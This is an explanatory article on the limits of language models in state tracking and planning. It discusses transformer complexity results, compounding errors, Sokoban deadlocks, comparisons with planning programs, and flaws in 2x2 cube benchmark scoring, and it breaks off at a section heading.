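Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A model with 60 layers therefore has 60 sequential stages of computation for each token it writes, whether the prompt lists ten moves or ten thousand.

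Theorists study the effect of this with problems such as tracking the order of five different cups in a row. Someone reads out a list of rearrangements, and the solver has to give the final order. The cups have 120 possible orders, and the rearrangements form a mathematical structure called S₅. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

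*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises the main results, which concern two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, if each gate can take something like a majority vote over many inputs. NC¹ allows the number of stages to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking S₅ is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass.

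The number of stages matters more here than the total amount of work. A network can merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Sixteen rearrangements take four stages and 1,024 take ten, so a network with a fixed number of layers can only handle lists up to a certain length.

The same result applies to the 2x2 cube, because its turns can put the corner pieces in any order, including every rearrangement of a chosen five. In the corridors of *SokoBench*, however, every move is the same, so tracking the player only requires counting, which TC⁰ circuits can do. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the models failed in long corridors.

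Small trained networks behave much as the theory predicts. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a fixed-depth transformer trained on S₅ sequences of up to 16 rearrangements. Even with eight times the usual training budget, it solved only sequences of up to six rearrangements and did no better than chance on those of twelve or more. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports similar failures for transformers and for state-space models, an alternative architecture. A simple recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each item, learned the task with a single layer.

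A transformer can escape the limit by using chain of thought, which means writing out its intermediate steps. If the model writes the order of the cups after each rearrangement, the next pass only has to apply one rearrangement to the order already written. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that, with chain of thought, transformers of just one or two layers can track S₅ and any other structure of this kind. The written steps make the output longer. Writing all 24 stickers after each of 100 cube turns takes 2,400 letters, and the model has to copy every one correctly.

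Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so the single-pass limit does not apply to them directly. That limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas test items are finite. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that the theorem does not establish what caused the errors on any particular finite test. If a reasoning model loses track of a cube after 20 turns, the theorem does not imply that the mistake was unavoidable.

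Transformers can also avoid some state tracking. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that they can reread their entire input, so they can often look something up instead of tracking it. In turn-by-turn play, for example, they can read the latest board. This works less well for a sequence of cube moves given in a single prompt, because no earlier line contains the current position of any sticker.

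### Carrying out a known plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested only whether models can carry out a plan, by giving them every step in advance. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn named one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

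Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy soon fell. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, was below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, the models did worse the more errors those answers contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The largest models were nearly perfect at that turn when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

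Self-conditioning would produce the rising error rate that the third row of the earlier table assumes, but it is unclear whether it explains the plateau and collapse in *SokoBench*. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they no longer saw their working from previous turns and treated each turn afresh. The models in *SokoBench* were also all reasoning models, but they answered in a single reply, so they could still see earlier mistakes in their working. Those mistakes might have a different effect from mistakes in earlier turns.

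Sinha and colleagues also draw an optimistic conclusion from the compounding formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can carry out about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to s. With s = 0.5, a model that is right 99% of the time manages 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time manages 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the achievable task ten times longer.

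They then measured how many additions a model could carry out in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek R1 managed over 100, although it was one of the models that failed in much shorter corridors. It may have done better at addition because each step has its own word, which the model can copy into its working and tick off, while the squares of a corridor all look the same. That supports the view that the models failed in corridors mainly because they miscounted.

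The addition task is easier than tracking a cube through a series of moves. The order of the numbers does not affect the total, so a model can add them in groups. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-reply version could in theory be done in parallel, and that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without an error by changing the test setup. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks needs 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Shojaee and colleagues had found that reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

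The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt gave the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the arrangement it would produce. A program passed that arrangement to the next call, so no prompt included the full move history. For each move, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong.

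If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model's error rate was around one in a thousand, which would mean roughly 1,000 mistakes over the whole task without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

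This result is strong evidence against the claim that small errors must eventually ruin any long task. When the state is written out after each move and there are enough votes, the number of steps is no longer the main obstacle. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model did no planning, and they say explicitly that they tested only execution. Voting also works only if the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one. That is a reasonable assumption for applying a given turn to a cube, but much less so for choosing a push in Sokoban, where the move that looks best may lead to a deadlock.

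*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also argues against the pessimistic reading of the compounding formula. It has a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a file into a short code, in a 196-step sequence of tool calls, each depending on earlier ones. The result is easy to check bit by bit. This method too relies on repeated sampling to make the arithmetic reliable, so it measures the model with that support.

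More recent models are also much better at following changing states without such support. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, tested them on Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. Some questions ask for the smallest number of moves that puts enough counters in a given place, or for the number of different states within reach. Others ask whether the system can get stuck. These are some of the scores from September 2026, on a test where guessing gives about 25%:

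| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 32.4% | 25.6% | 24.4% |

The last of these models is also in *SokoBench*. It did little better than guessing even on the easy questions, and the newer models scored far higher. More reasoning effort also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hard questions from 31.3% to 77.8%. The Petri net questions require search as well as tracking, so the scores do not show how long a corridor these models could solve. But they do weaken the suggestion in *SokoBench* that more reasoning would not overcome the problem. That suggestion was based on three models from 2025, two of which were tested only at medium effort.

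## Planning ahead in Sokoban

In a corridor with one box, the player has nothing to decide. A full Sokoban level has several boxes and usually more than one possible push, and the player cannot undo a push. A model can track every position correctly and still fail by choosing the wrong push.

Each added box multiplies the number of positions. A board with n floor squares and b boxes has at most

C(n, b) × (n − b)

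arrangements, where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose squares for the boxes and n − b is the number of squares left for the player. With 40 floor squares, that is 1,560 arrangements for one box, 365,560 for three and about 25 billion for ten. The boxes also get in each other's way. As *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026), a paper on generating levels, explains, a player cannot treat a level as one separate task per box, because moving any box changes where the player can walk. The order of the pushes matters as much as where the boxes end up.

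### A deadlock worked through

The board below has ten floor squares, like the one-box board in the first section, but its second box raises the maximum number of arrangements from 90 to 360.

```
######
#___##
#PX_O#
####_#
####X#
####O#
######
```

The upper box is two squares to the left of a target, and the player is directly to the box's left. The moves Right, Right would put the box on the target, but the first move already makes the puzzle unsolvable. It pushes the box to (2,3), the only square connecting the room to the shaft where the lower box stands. The player can't get to the other side to push the box back, and there is a wall below it. The only remaining push is another Right, which puts the box on the target in the bend of the passage, where it can't be moved again. One of the two boxes is then in place and the player can still walk around the room, but can't reach the lower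 box.

The solution moves the lower box first. Up, Right, Right, Down, Right, Down, Down takes the player past the upper box and into the shaft, and the final Down pushes the lower box onto its target. Up, Up, Left, Up, Left, Left, Down returns the player to the start, and Right, Right finishes the level. The way back has another trap. After Up, Up, Left, the player is next to the upper box, and one more Left would push it into the corner at (2,1).

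Monti and colleagues describe a notation with lowercase letters for ordinary moves and capitals for pushes. In this notation, the solution is urrdrdDuululldRR, which has 16 moves, only three of them pushes. The player's first push can move the upper box right or left, or the lower box down, but only pushing the lower box down keeps the puzzle solvable.

*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deadlocks into four kinds: a box in a corner, a box against a wall with no target it can reach, boxes that block each other, and positions that only a full search proves unsolvable. The position after the first Right is the fourth kind. The box is not in a corner and can still reach a target, so a player who checks only that box will miss the deadlock. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes test levels built around such pushes, which are legal but cause problems several moves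 later.

### Language models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with some of the best planning programs. They took eight domains from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Many were far larger than the tasks in PlanBench. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The Sokoban levels had between one and 78 boxes, and the longest plan that the planning program LAMA found for them had 860 steps.

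Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools. VAL, a standard validator for PDDL plans, replayed every answer, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The planners LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The 2026 version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

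| Solver | Sokoban (of 45) | Sokoban, random names | All domains (of 360) | All domains, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 21 | 21 | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 17 | 17 | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 22 | 22 | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 0 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 7 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 6 | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 11 | 233 | 203 |
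| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 14 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks overall than any of the planning programs, but on Sokoban it solved seven fewer than Scorpion Maidu. There were only 45 Sokoban tasks, so chance could explain part of that gap. The levels were also hard for the programs, none of which solved even half of them.

### Why Sokoban lags behind

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains. It solved 21 more tasks in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with different allergies, and 15 more in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. It solved 25 fewer across the other six domains. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Childsnack, a model that has worked out how to serve one child can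 use much the same steps for the others.

Sokoban has no such routine, because the right order of pushes depends on each level's walls. Irreversible pushes are only part of the difficulty. In the usual form of Spanner, the path to the gate runs one way, so the worker can't go back for a forgotten spanner, but picking up every spanner on the way avoids this danger on every task. No equally simple rule keeps a Sokoban player safe. Avoiding corners helps, but it would not have prevented the fatal push in the example above.

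Without a rule, the solver has to search. A planning program can examine millions of positions in half an hour and return to an earlier one whenever a line of play fails. A language model without tools has to search in its written reasoning, which for Gemini 3.1 Pro had a limit of 65,536 tokens. If describing a position takes 50 tokens, the model can describe about 1,300 positions within that limit. It therefore has to rule out most pushes by judgement, which is difficult because a push that looks good can make the puzzle unsolvable.

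Deadlocks cannot fully explain the weak domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro was even further behind in Rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The rovers travel between waypoints, collect samples, take pictures and send back data, so the solver has to coordinate several vehicles with different jobs.

### Random names and a familiar game

The columns for random names show a second run, in which Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate (a type of fact, such as "is at") and object name with a random string. This change doesn't affect a planning program. DeepSeek R1 went from ten solved Sokoban problems to none and GPT-5 solved fewer than half as many as before, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only went from 15 to 14. By the reasoning behind PlanBench's obfuscated problems, this would suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro was using the rules in the prompt rather than what it had learned about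 Sokoban in training.

That conclusion does not follow for Sokoban, because replacing the names did not make the game unfamiliar to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised the game from its structure, a grid with objects to push. It could then use whatever it had learned about Sokoban in training, including which pushes to avoid.

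Recognition doesn't seem to explain the high scores, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recognised Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport, but never the other four domains. When random names replaced the normal ones, the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its memory of the games had been making up for the missing names, it should have lost more tasks in the unrecognised domains, but it lost seven in each group. The scores for single domains are too noisy for a finer comparison. In Transport, it solved 34 tasks with random names and 30 with normal ones, so a change of one task in Sokoban means little.

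Unfamiliar names can still hurt a model's performance a great deal. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld while keeping the rules and the shortest plans the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules. In that experiment, unfamiliar words made it harder to write legal actions, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong legal push. Either problem could explain GPT-5's drop from 15 Sokoban levels to seven.

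### Plans of 200 steps and corridors of 25 moves

Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps. GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for Miconic, in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. In the corridors of *SokoBench*, accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. These results are hard to compare directly because Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many of the long plans were for Sokoban.

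Newer models account for some of the difference. Within OpenAI's GPT series, the number of solved tasks rose from none for GPT-3.5 to 20 for GPT-4.1 and 205 for GPT-5. But model age cannot explain the results for DeepSeek R1, which was tested in both studies, though perhaps not in the same release. It failed in the long corridors but solved 157 of the planning tasks, ten of them in Sokoban.

The encoding probably matters more for DeepSeek R1. With PDDL, a model can write a route as a chain of named squares and check each step against the list of neighbours instead of counting identical symbols. In the maze experiments described earlier, lists of neighbours helped some models greatly.

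The type of task matters too. A long Miconic plan consists of many short jobs, each for a named passenger, so the model can check them off one by one, like the words in the addition test. An unnecessary stop makes the plan longer but still valid, whereas a corridor solution must repeat one move an exact number of times. Running the same model on the same corridors in both notations would show how much of the failure comes from the drawing and how much from the repetition.

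Plan length alone is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models of late 2026. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on 400 puzzles in which the player slides numbered tiles into order on a 4x4 board by moving a blank space. Some boards also had fixed blocks. The models had to write the whole solution in one reply, without tools, three times for each board. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each got all 1,200 answers right. On the boards whose shortest solutions take 50 or 60 moves, Astra's answers averaged about 126 moves, about 71 more than necessary, and every move was legal. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved only 11.7% of the same boards.

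These sliding puzzles are easier to plan than Sokoban. Cheng and Ling chose boards whose shortest solutions bring a tile closer to its place with every move. Players can also put the tiles in order row by row with a standard method, and *PACE* (2026) notes that mistakes in them are reversible. Astra found a shortest solution in 26.7% of its attempts at the boards that need 10 to 40 moves, but its detours only added moves, whereas one wrong push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable.

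### Scores on text boards

Sokoban also appears in suites of video games adapted for language models. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six games, in which the model chooses an action after each new state. Given only screenshots, most models scored zero on Sokoban. The suite can also provide a text table of the position of each box and wall, and a memory of recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. With both, OpenAI's o3 scored 8.0, o4-mini 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o stayed at zero. These scores are game points, so they are not comparable with percentages of solved levels.

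A smaller experiment in *lmgame-Bench* tested the text table and memory separately. The table raised o4-mini's score from 1.3 to 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.0 to 6.0. Memory alone changed neither score. Three models without reasoning training scored zero under every condition. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the gains from the table are large compared with the variation between runs.

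In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2026 on 200 Sokoban levels with one or two boxes. Each model had eight attempts at every level and up to 60 moves per attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 70.9%, GPT-5.6 Terra 66.2%, Kimi K2.6 45.7% and the small Qwen3.5-9B 6.2%.

The models normally received the boards as screenshots, and misreading them caused some of the failures. Li, Zhang and colleagues mainly studied pairs of models, in which a planner sets the next sub-goal and an actor chooses the moves. In one game, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far to the right and pushed the box twice instead of once, which caused a deadlock. When two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked together, they disagreed about the state of the game at 41.6% of handovers with screenshots and at 2.5% with text. A deadlock is therefore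 not always evidence of bad planning, because the push may have been a good one for the board as the model misread it.

Zhang and colleagues separated reading, tracking and planning by testing each on the same kind of board. Their main test, from November 2026, has 225 levels with one to three boxes on boards up to ten squares wide. The reference solutions take between two and 67 moves, with a median of 19, and the models could use up to three times as many. These are the results when the models received the boards as character grids:

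| Test | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result of one move | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Give the player's position after 5 to 20 moves | 86.7% | 99.2% |
| Sokoban, whole solution | 66.2% | 80.0% |
| Sokoban, up to three moves per turn | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Maze, whole solution | 82.2% | 98.7% |
| Maze, up to three moves per turn | 96.4% | 100.0% |

GPT-6.1 was weaker at tracking the board and gained 19 percentage points in Sokoban when it saw the board again after every few moves. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which tracked the board almost perfectly, gained only four. With few tracking errors left, the two models performed about equally well, and deadlocks ended 64 of the 69 games that they failed in turn-by-turn play.

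Most of the deadlocks that could be sorted by type were simple. When GPT-6.1 gave its whole solution in a single reply, it reached a deadlock on 22 levels. In 17 of them, it had pushed a box into a corner or against a wall with no target within reach, mistakes that the prompt in *MAGE* warns against. In only four could nothing short of a full search prove the position unsolvable. Levels with more boxes were harder. In the same single-reply setting, GPT-6.1 solved 58 of the 75 one-box levels, 51 of the two-box levels and 40 of the three-box levels.

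The mazes use the same kind of grid without boxes, so the player can undo every move. Both models did better on them, which fits the view that permanent mistakes make Sokoban hard. But the mazes also have shorter solutions, of at most 17 moves, and require tracking only the player's position, which could also explain the better results.

Smaller models failed at a much earlier step. Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models, and four did little better than guessing when asked what a single move would do on a text board. When the question described the contents of the next two squares in words, three of these four answered between 89% and 98% correctly. These three could apply the rules for pushing but could not find the right squares in the grid. A model can therefore score near zero on Sokoban because it cannot read the board, which leaves its planning untested.

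### The dispute over whether language models can plan

PlanBench was one of several studies from 2023 and 2024 that found language models unable to plan reliably. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan but can help other programs to do so, by suggesting plans as long as a separate program checks them. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the earlier conclusion no longer holds for the newest models. Their evidence is strong because the tasks were new and large, a validator checked every plan, and the models had no outside help.

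In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues still described language models as unreliable planners and cited a finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks. That figure cannot apply to the models Corrêa and colleagues tested, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of their tasks. The disagreement is partly about which models each side means.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that the latest models can plan, but argues that counting solved tasks doesn't show how good the plans are or how the models found them. Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that planning programs still have a decisive advantage at the harder task. These programs also use far less computing power. They need one processor core and often finish in seconds, while a large language model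 runs on many specialised chips.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) make a more sceptical case in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. Across four models and several prompting methods, the best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan. When models acted step by step through tools, with one forbidden action ending the attempt, the best result was 40%. In principle, acting step by step should never be worse, because a model could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. In practice, the models mostly acted without checking the current state. One of the four was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

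Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models reported this in fewer than 10% of attempts. In Sokoban, a model with the same weakness would keep pushing boxes after making a level unsolvable. Success rates don't measure this weakness, because a deadlocked level counts as failed whether the test stops at the first deadlock or lets play continue. A test could measure it directly by showing a model a mix of solvable positions and deadlocked ones, like the position after the first Right in the example above, and asking which can still be solved.

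## Solving a scrambled 2x2 cube

The 2x2 cube is hard for a language model because every turn moves half of the 24 stickers, and the colours give little indication of how far the cube is from solved. A player can undo any turn, though, whereas a wrong push in Sokoban can be permanent.

### One turn, written out

In the table below, the four letters for each face run from top left to bottom right, as seen when looking straight at that face. The top row of each side face touches the up face.

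| Turns from solved | Up | Down | Left | Right | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WWWW | YYYY | OOOO | RRRR | GGGG | BBBB |
| U | WWWW | YYYY | GGOO | BBRR | RRGG | OOBB |
| U, R | WRWG | YBYO | GGOO | RBRB | RYGY | WOWB |
| U, D' | WWWW | YYYY | GGGG | BBBB | RRRR | OOOO |

The turn U moves the top row of the front face to the left face, the left face's top row to the back, the back's to the right and the right's to the front. The four stickers on the up face also change places, but they are all white, so that face looks the same in the text. The turn moves 12 stickers on five faces.

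The turn R is harder to follow in text. It changes all four letters of the right face, the second and fourth letters of the up, down and front faces, and the first and third letters of the back face. The back face differs because it is viewed from behind, which puts its left column next to the right face. Stickers also swap order when they move onto or off the back face. Before R, the back face's left column has orange above blue, and afterwards the down face has blue above orange. A model has to apply a rule like this without error, then apply a different one to the result.

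Counting correct stickers is a poor way to measure progress. A quarter turn of the top layer (U) on a solved cube leaves 16 of the 24 stickers in place. A second U also leaves 16 in place, but the cube is now two quarter turns from solved instead of one. If only two corner pieces are twisted, 18 stickers are in place, but the solution is much longer because the solver has to disturb correct pieces and then restore them.

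People usually solve the cube with a memorised method. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common one for the 3x3x3 cube, which solves it layer by layer in seven steps. The 2x2 cube has only corners, so it needs just three of these steps: placing the bottom corners, moving the top corners to the right positions, and twisting them the right way round. A model that remembers the turns for each step doesn't need to search, but it has to track the stickers through a long solution.

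### Two answers to a one-turn scramble

After U, the cube can be solved with U', which undoes the turn. D' also solves it, by turning the bottom layer in the same direction as U turned the top one. The result, shown in the last row of the table, has a single colour on every face and is the same as rotating a whole solved cube. This doesn't work on a 3x3x3 cube, because the middle layer would not turn with the other two.

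Every other turn matches a turn of the opposite face in the same way. If it doesn't matter how the player holds the cube, the 12 quarter turns lead from a solved cube to only six different positions, and either of two turns solves each one.

A program that compares the final string with the original one would reject D'. Wang and colleagues' prompt requires each face to have a single colour, so a rotated solved cube should count. But they also describe the task as restoring the cube's "original state", which could exclude rotated cubes.

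MLPro's *Rubik's Cube 2x2x2*, an environment for training game-playing programs, avoids the ambiguity by allowing turns of only the front, right and up faces. The bottom-back-left corner therefore never moves, and the cube has only one solved state. These turns can still produce every position. However, the environment represents each position as a single number, which would give a language model no information about the colours, so a text version would have to list the colour of each sticker.

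### What scramble depth hides

Scramble depth is the number of random turns applied to a solved cube. It can be greater than the solution distance because random turns can cancel. If a generator picks each turn at random from the 12 quarter turns, regardless of earlier turns, then after U, two of the 12 choices (U' and D') solve the cube again, so one in six two-turn scrambles is already solved.

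A three-turn scramble can end one turn from solved in three ways:

- The first two turns cancel (probability 1/6), and any third turn leaves the cube one turn away.
- The first two turns add up to a half turn of one layer (1/6), and the third turn is one of the four that reduce it to a quarter turn (1/3). The chance of both is 1/18.
- The first two turns are on different axes (2/3), and the third cancels the second (1/6). The chance of both is 1/9.

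These add up to 1/3. The same method gives the fourth row of this table, which counts quarter turns:

| Scramble depth | Already solved | 1 turn away | 2 turns away | 3 turns away | 4 turns away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 0% | 40.7% | 0% | 53.7% |

A model that can solve only cubes one turn from solved would therefore score 33% at depth 3.

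Wang and colleagues define depth as the number of random rotations and mention no rule against cancelling turns. One of their results suggests that there was none. They trained a small model only on one-turn scrambles and then tested it on deeper ones. Suppose that it learned to solve cubes a quarter turn or a half turn of one layer away from solved, and nothing else. If it starts with a solved cube, it has to make a turn and then undo it. These are its expected scores if the turns are independent, next to its actual scores:

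| Scramble depth | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 31% |
| 4 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 14% | 12% |

The actual scores fall in pairs, as expected, instead of dropping at every depth. If the generator had refused any turn that directly undid the previous one, the expected scores would be 27% at depth 2 and 21% at depth 3. Independent turns explain the scores well, though the match isn't proof, because the model may have picked up some further skill. Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that training on easier cubes carries over to harder ones, but for the model trained at depth 1, cancelling turns could account for all of the apparent carry-over.

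A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing cubes according to their solution distance, using a table of the shortest solutions.

### Scores on all three puzzles

Wang and colleagues tested models on Sokoban, the cube and 4x4 Sudoku with the same evaluation code. The table gives the success rates of models that had no extra training on the puzzles:

| Model | Cube, depth 1 | Cube, depth 2 | Cube, depth 3 | Sokoban, 1 box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | 4x4 Sudoku |
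|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 28% | 16% | 97% | 59% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% | 19% | 0% | 95% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 56% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 22% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 10% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 6% | 10% | 35% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14% | 4% | 4% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 5% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
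| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-1B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The larger ones did far worse on the cube than on the other puzzles, even at depth 1, where a single turn would have solved it. The order of the models at that depth makes it doubtful that they failed because they could not simulate a turn. Qwen2.5-7B almost equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models, beat GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

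A comparison with random play helps to explain this. At depth 1, a single random turn solves the cube one time in six if a rotated solved cube counts, and one time in 12 if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 25 turns in training. If the tests used the same limit, random play would solve about 21% of one-turn scrambles, counting rotated solved cubes. Most of these successes would come on the first turn, because a player who misses it tends to move further from the solution.

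Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31% is therefore only modestly better than random play, and the three smaller Qwen models scored about what one random turn would achieve. Gemini's 16% at depth 3 is also weak evidence of how well it finds longer solutions. If a third of the depth 3 cubes were one turn from solved and Gemini solved 31% of those, they would account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points.

### Scores below chance

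GPT-5-nano's 0% is the oddest figure in the table. A model that picked legal turns at random would solve at least one in 12 one-turn scrambles on average. Even with only 100 cubes in the test and the stricter rule about rotation, the chance of it failing on all of them is about one in 6,000. A lack of skill alone can't explain a score worse than random guessing, so something else must have lowered GPT-5-nano's result.

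The program may not have received usable turns. The *RAGEN* code, which ran the tests, extracts the actions from each reply and passes them to the puzzle. GPT-5-nano scored 96% on one-box Sokoban and 100% on Sudoku, so it could follow the general answer format, and any problem with the turns must be specific to the cube. The model might have sent half turns such as R2, which the prompt does not list, or written the prime sign with a different kind of apostrophe.

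A length limit could also have caused it. GPT-5-nano is a reasoning model, and tracking 24 stickers takes far more reasoning than filling a cell in a 4x4 Sudoku. If it reached the limit before writing an answer, it would have lost a game that a small model could win by quickly naming a turn.

Another possibility is that a model may consistently find the right layer but turn it the wrong way. If the scramble is U, the model replies with U instead of U', which leaves the top layer half a turn out. Another U leaves the layer a quarter turn out in the other direction. The right move is now U, but the model replies with U', which returns the layer to the half turn. This can repeat until the model runs out of turns, so it scores zero despite choosing the right layer every time. Such a mistake is plausible because the prompt does not explain how the 24 stickers are arranged in the text.

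GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini all scored 0% at depth 2. If one in six of these cubes starts out solved and the program gave credit for it immediately, no model could score that low. The program may therefore check for success only after a turn. In that case, a model that recognises a solved cube still has to turn it and turn it back, and the prompt gives it no way to answer that no turn is needed.

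Running a random player through the same test and publishing the share of unusable replies would help distinguish between these explanations. Without that information, the low cube scores are weak evidence about spatial reasoning.

### Separating the skills on a larger cube

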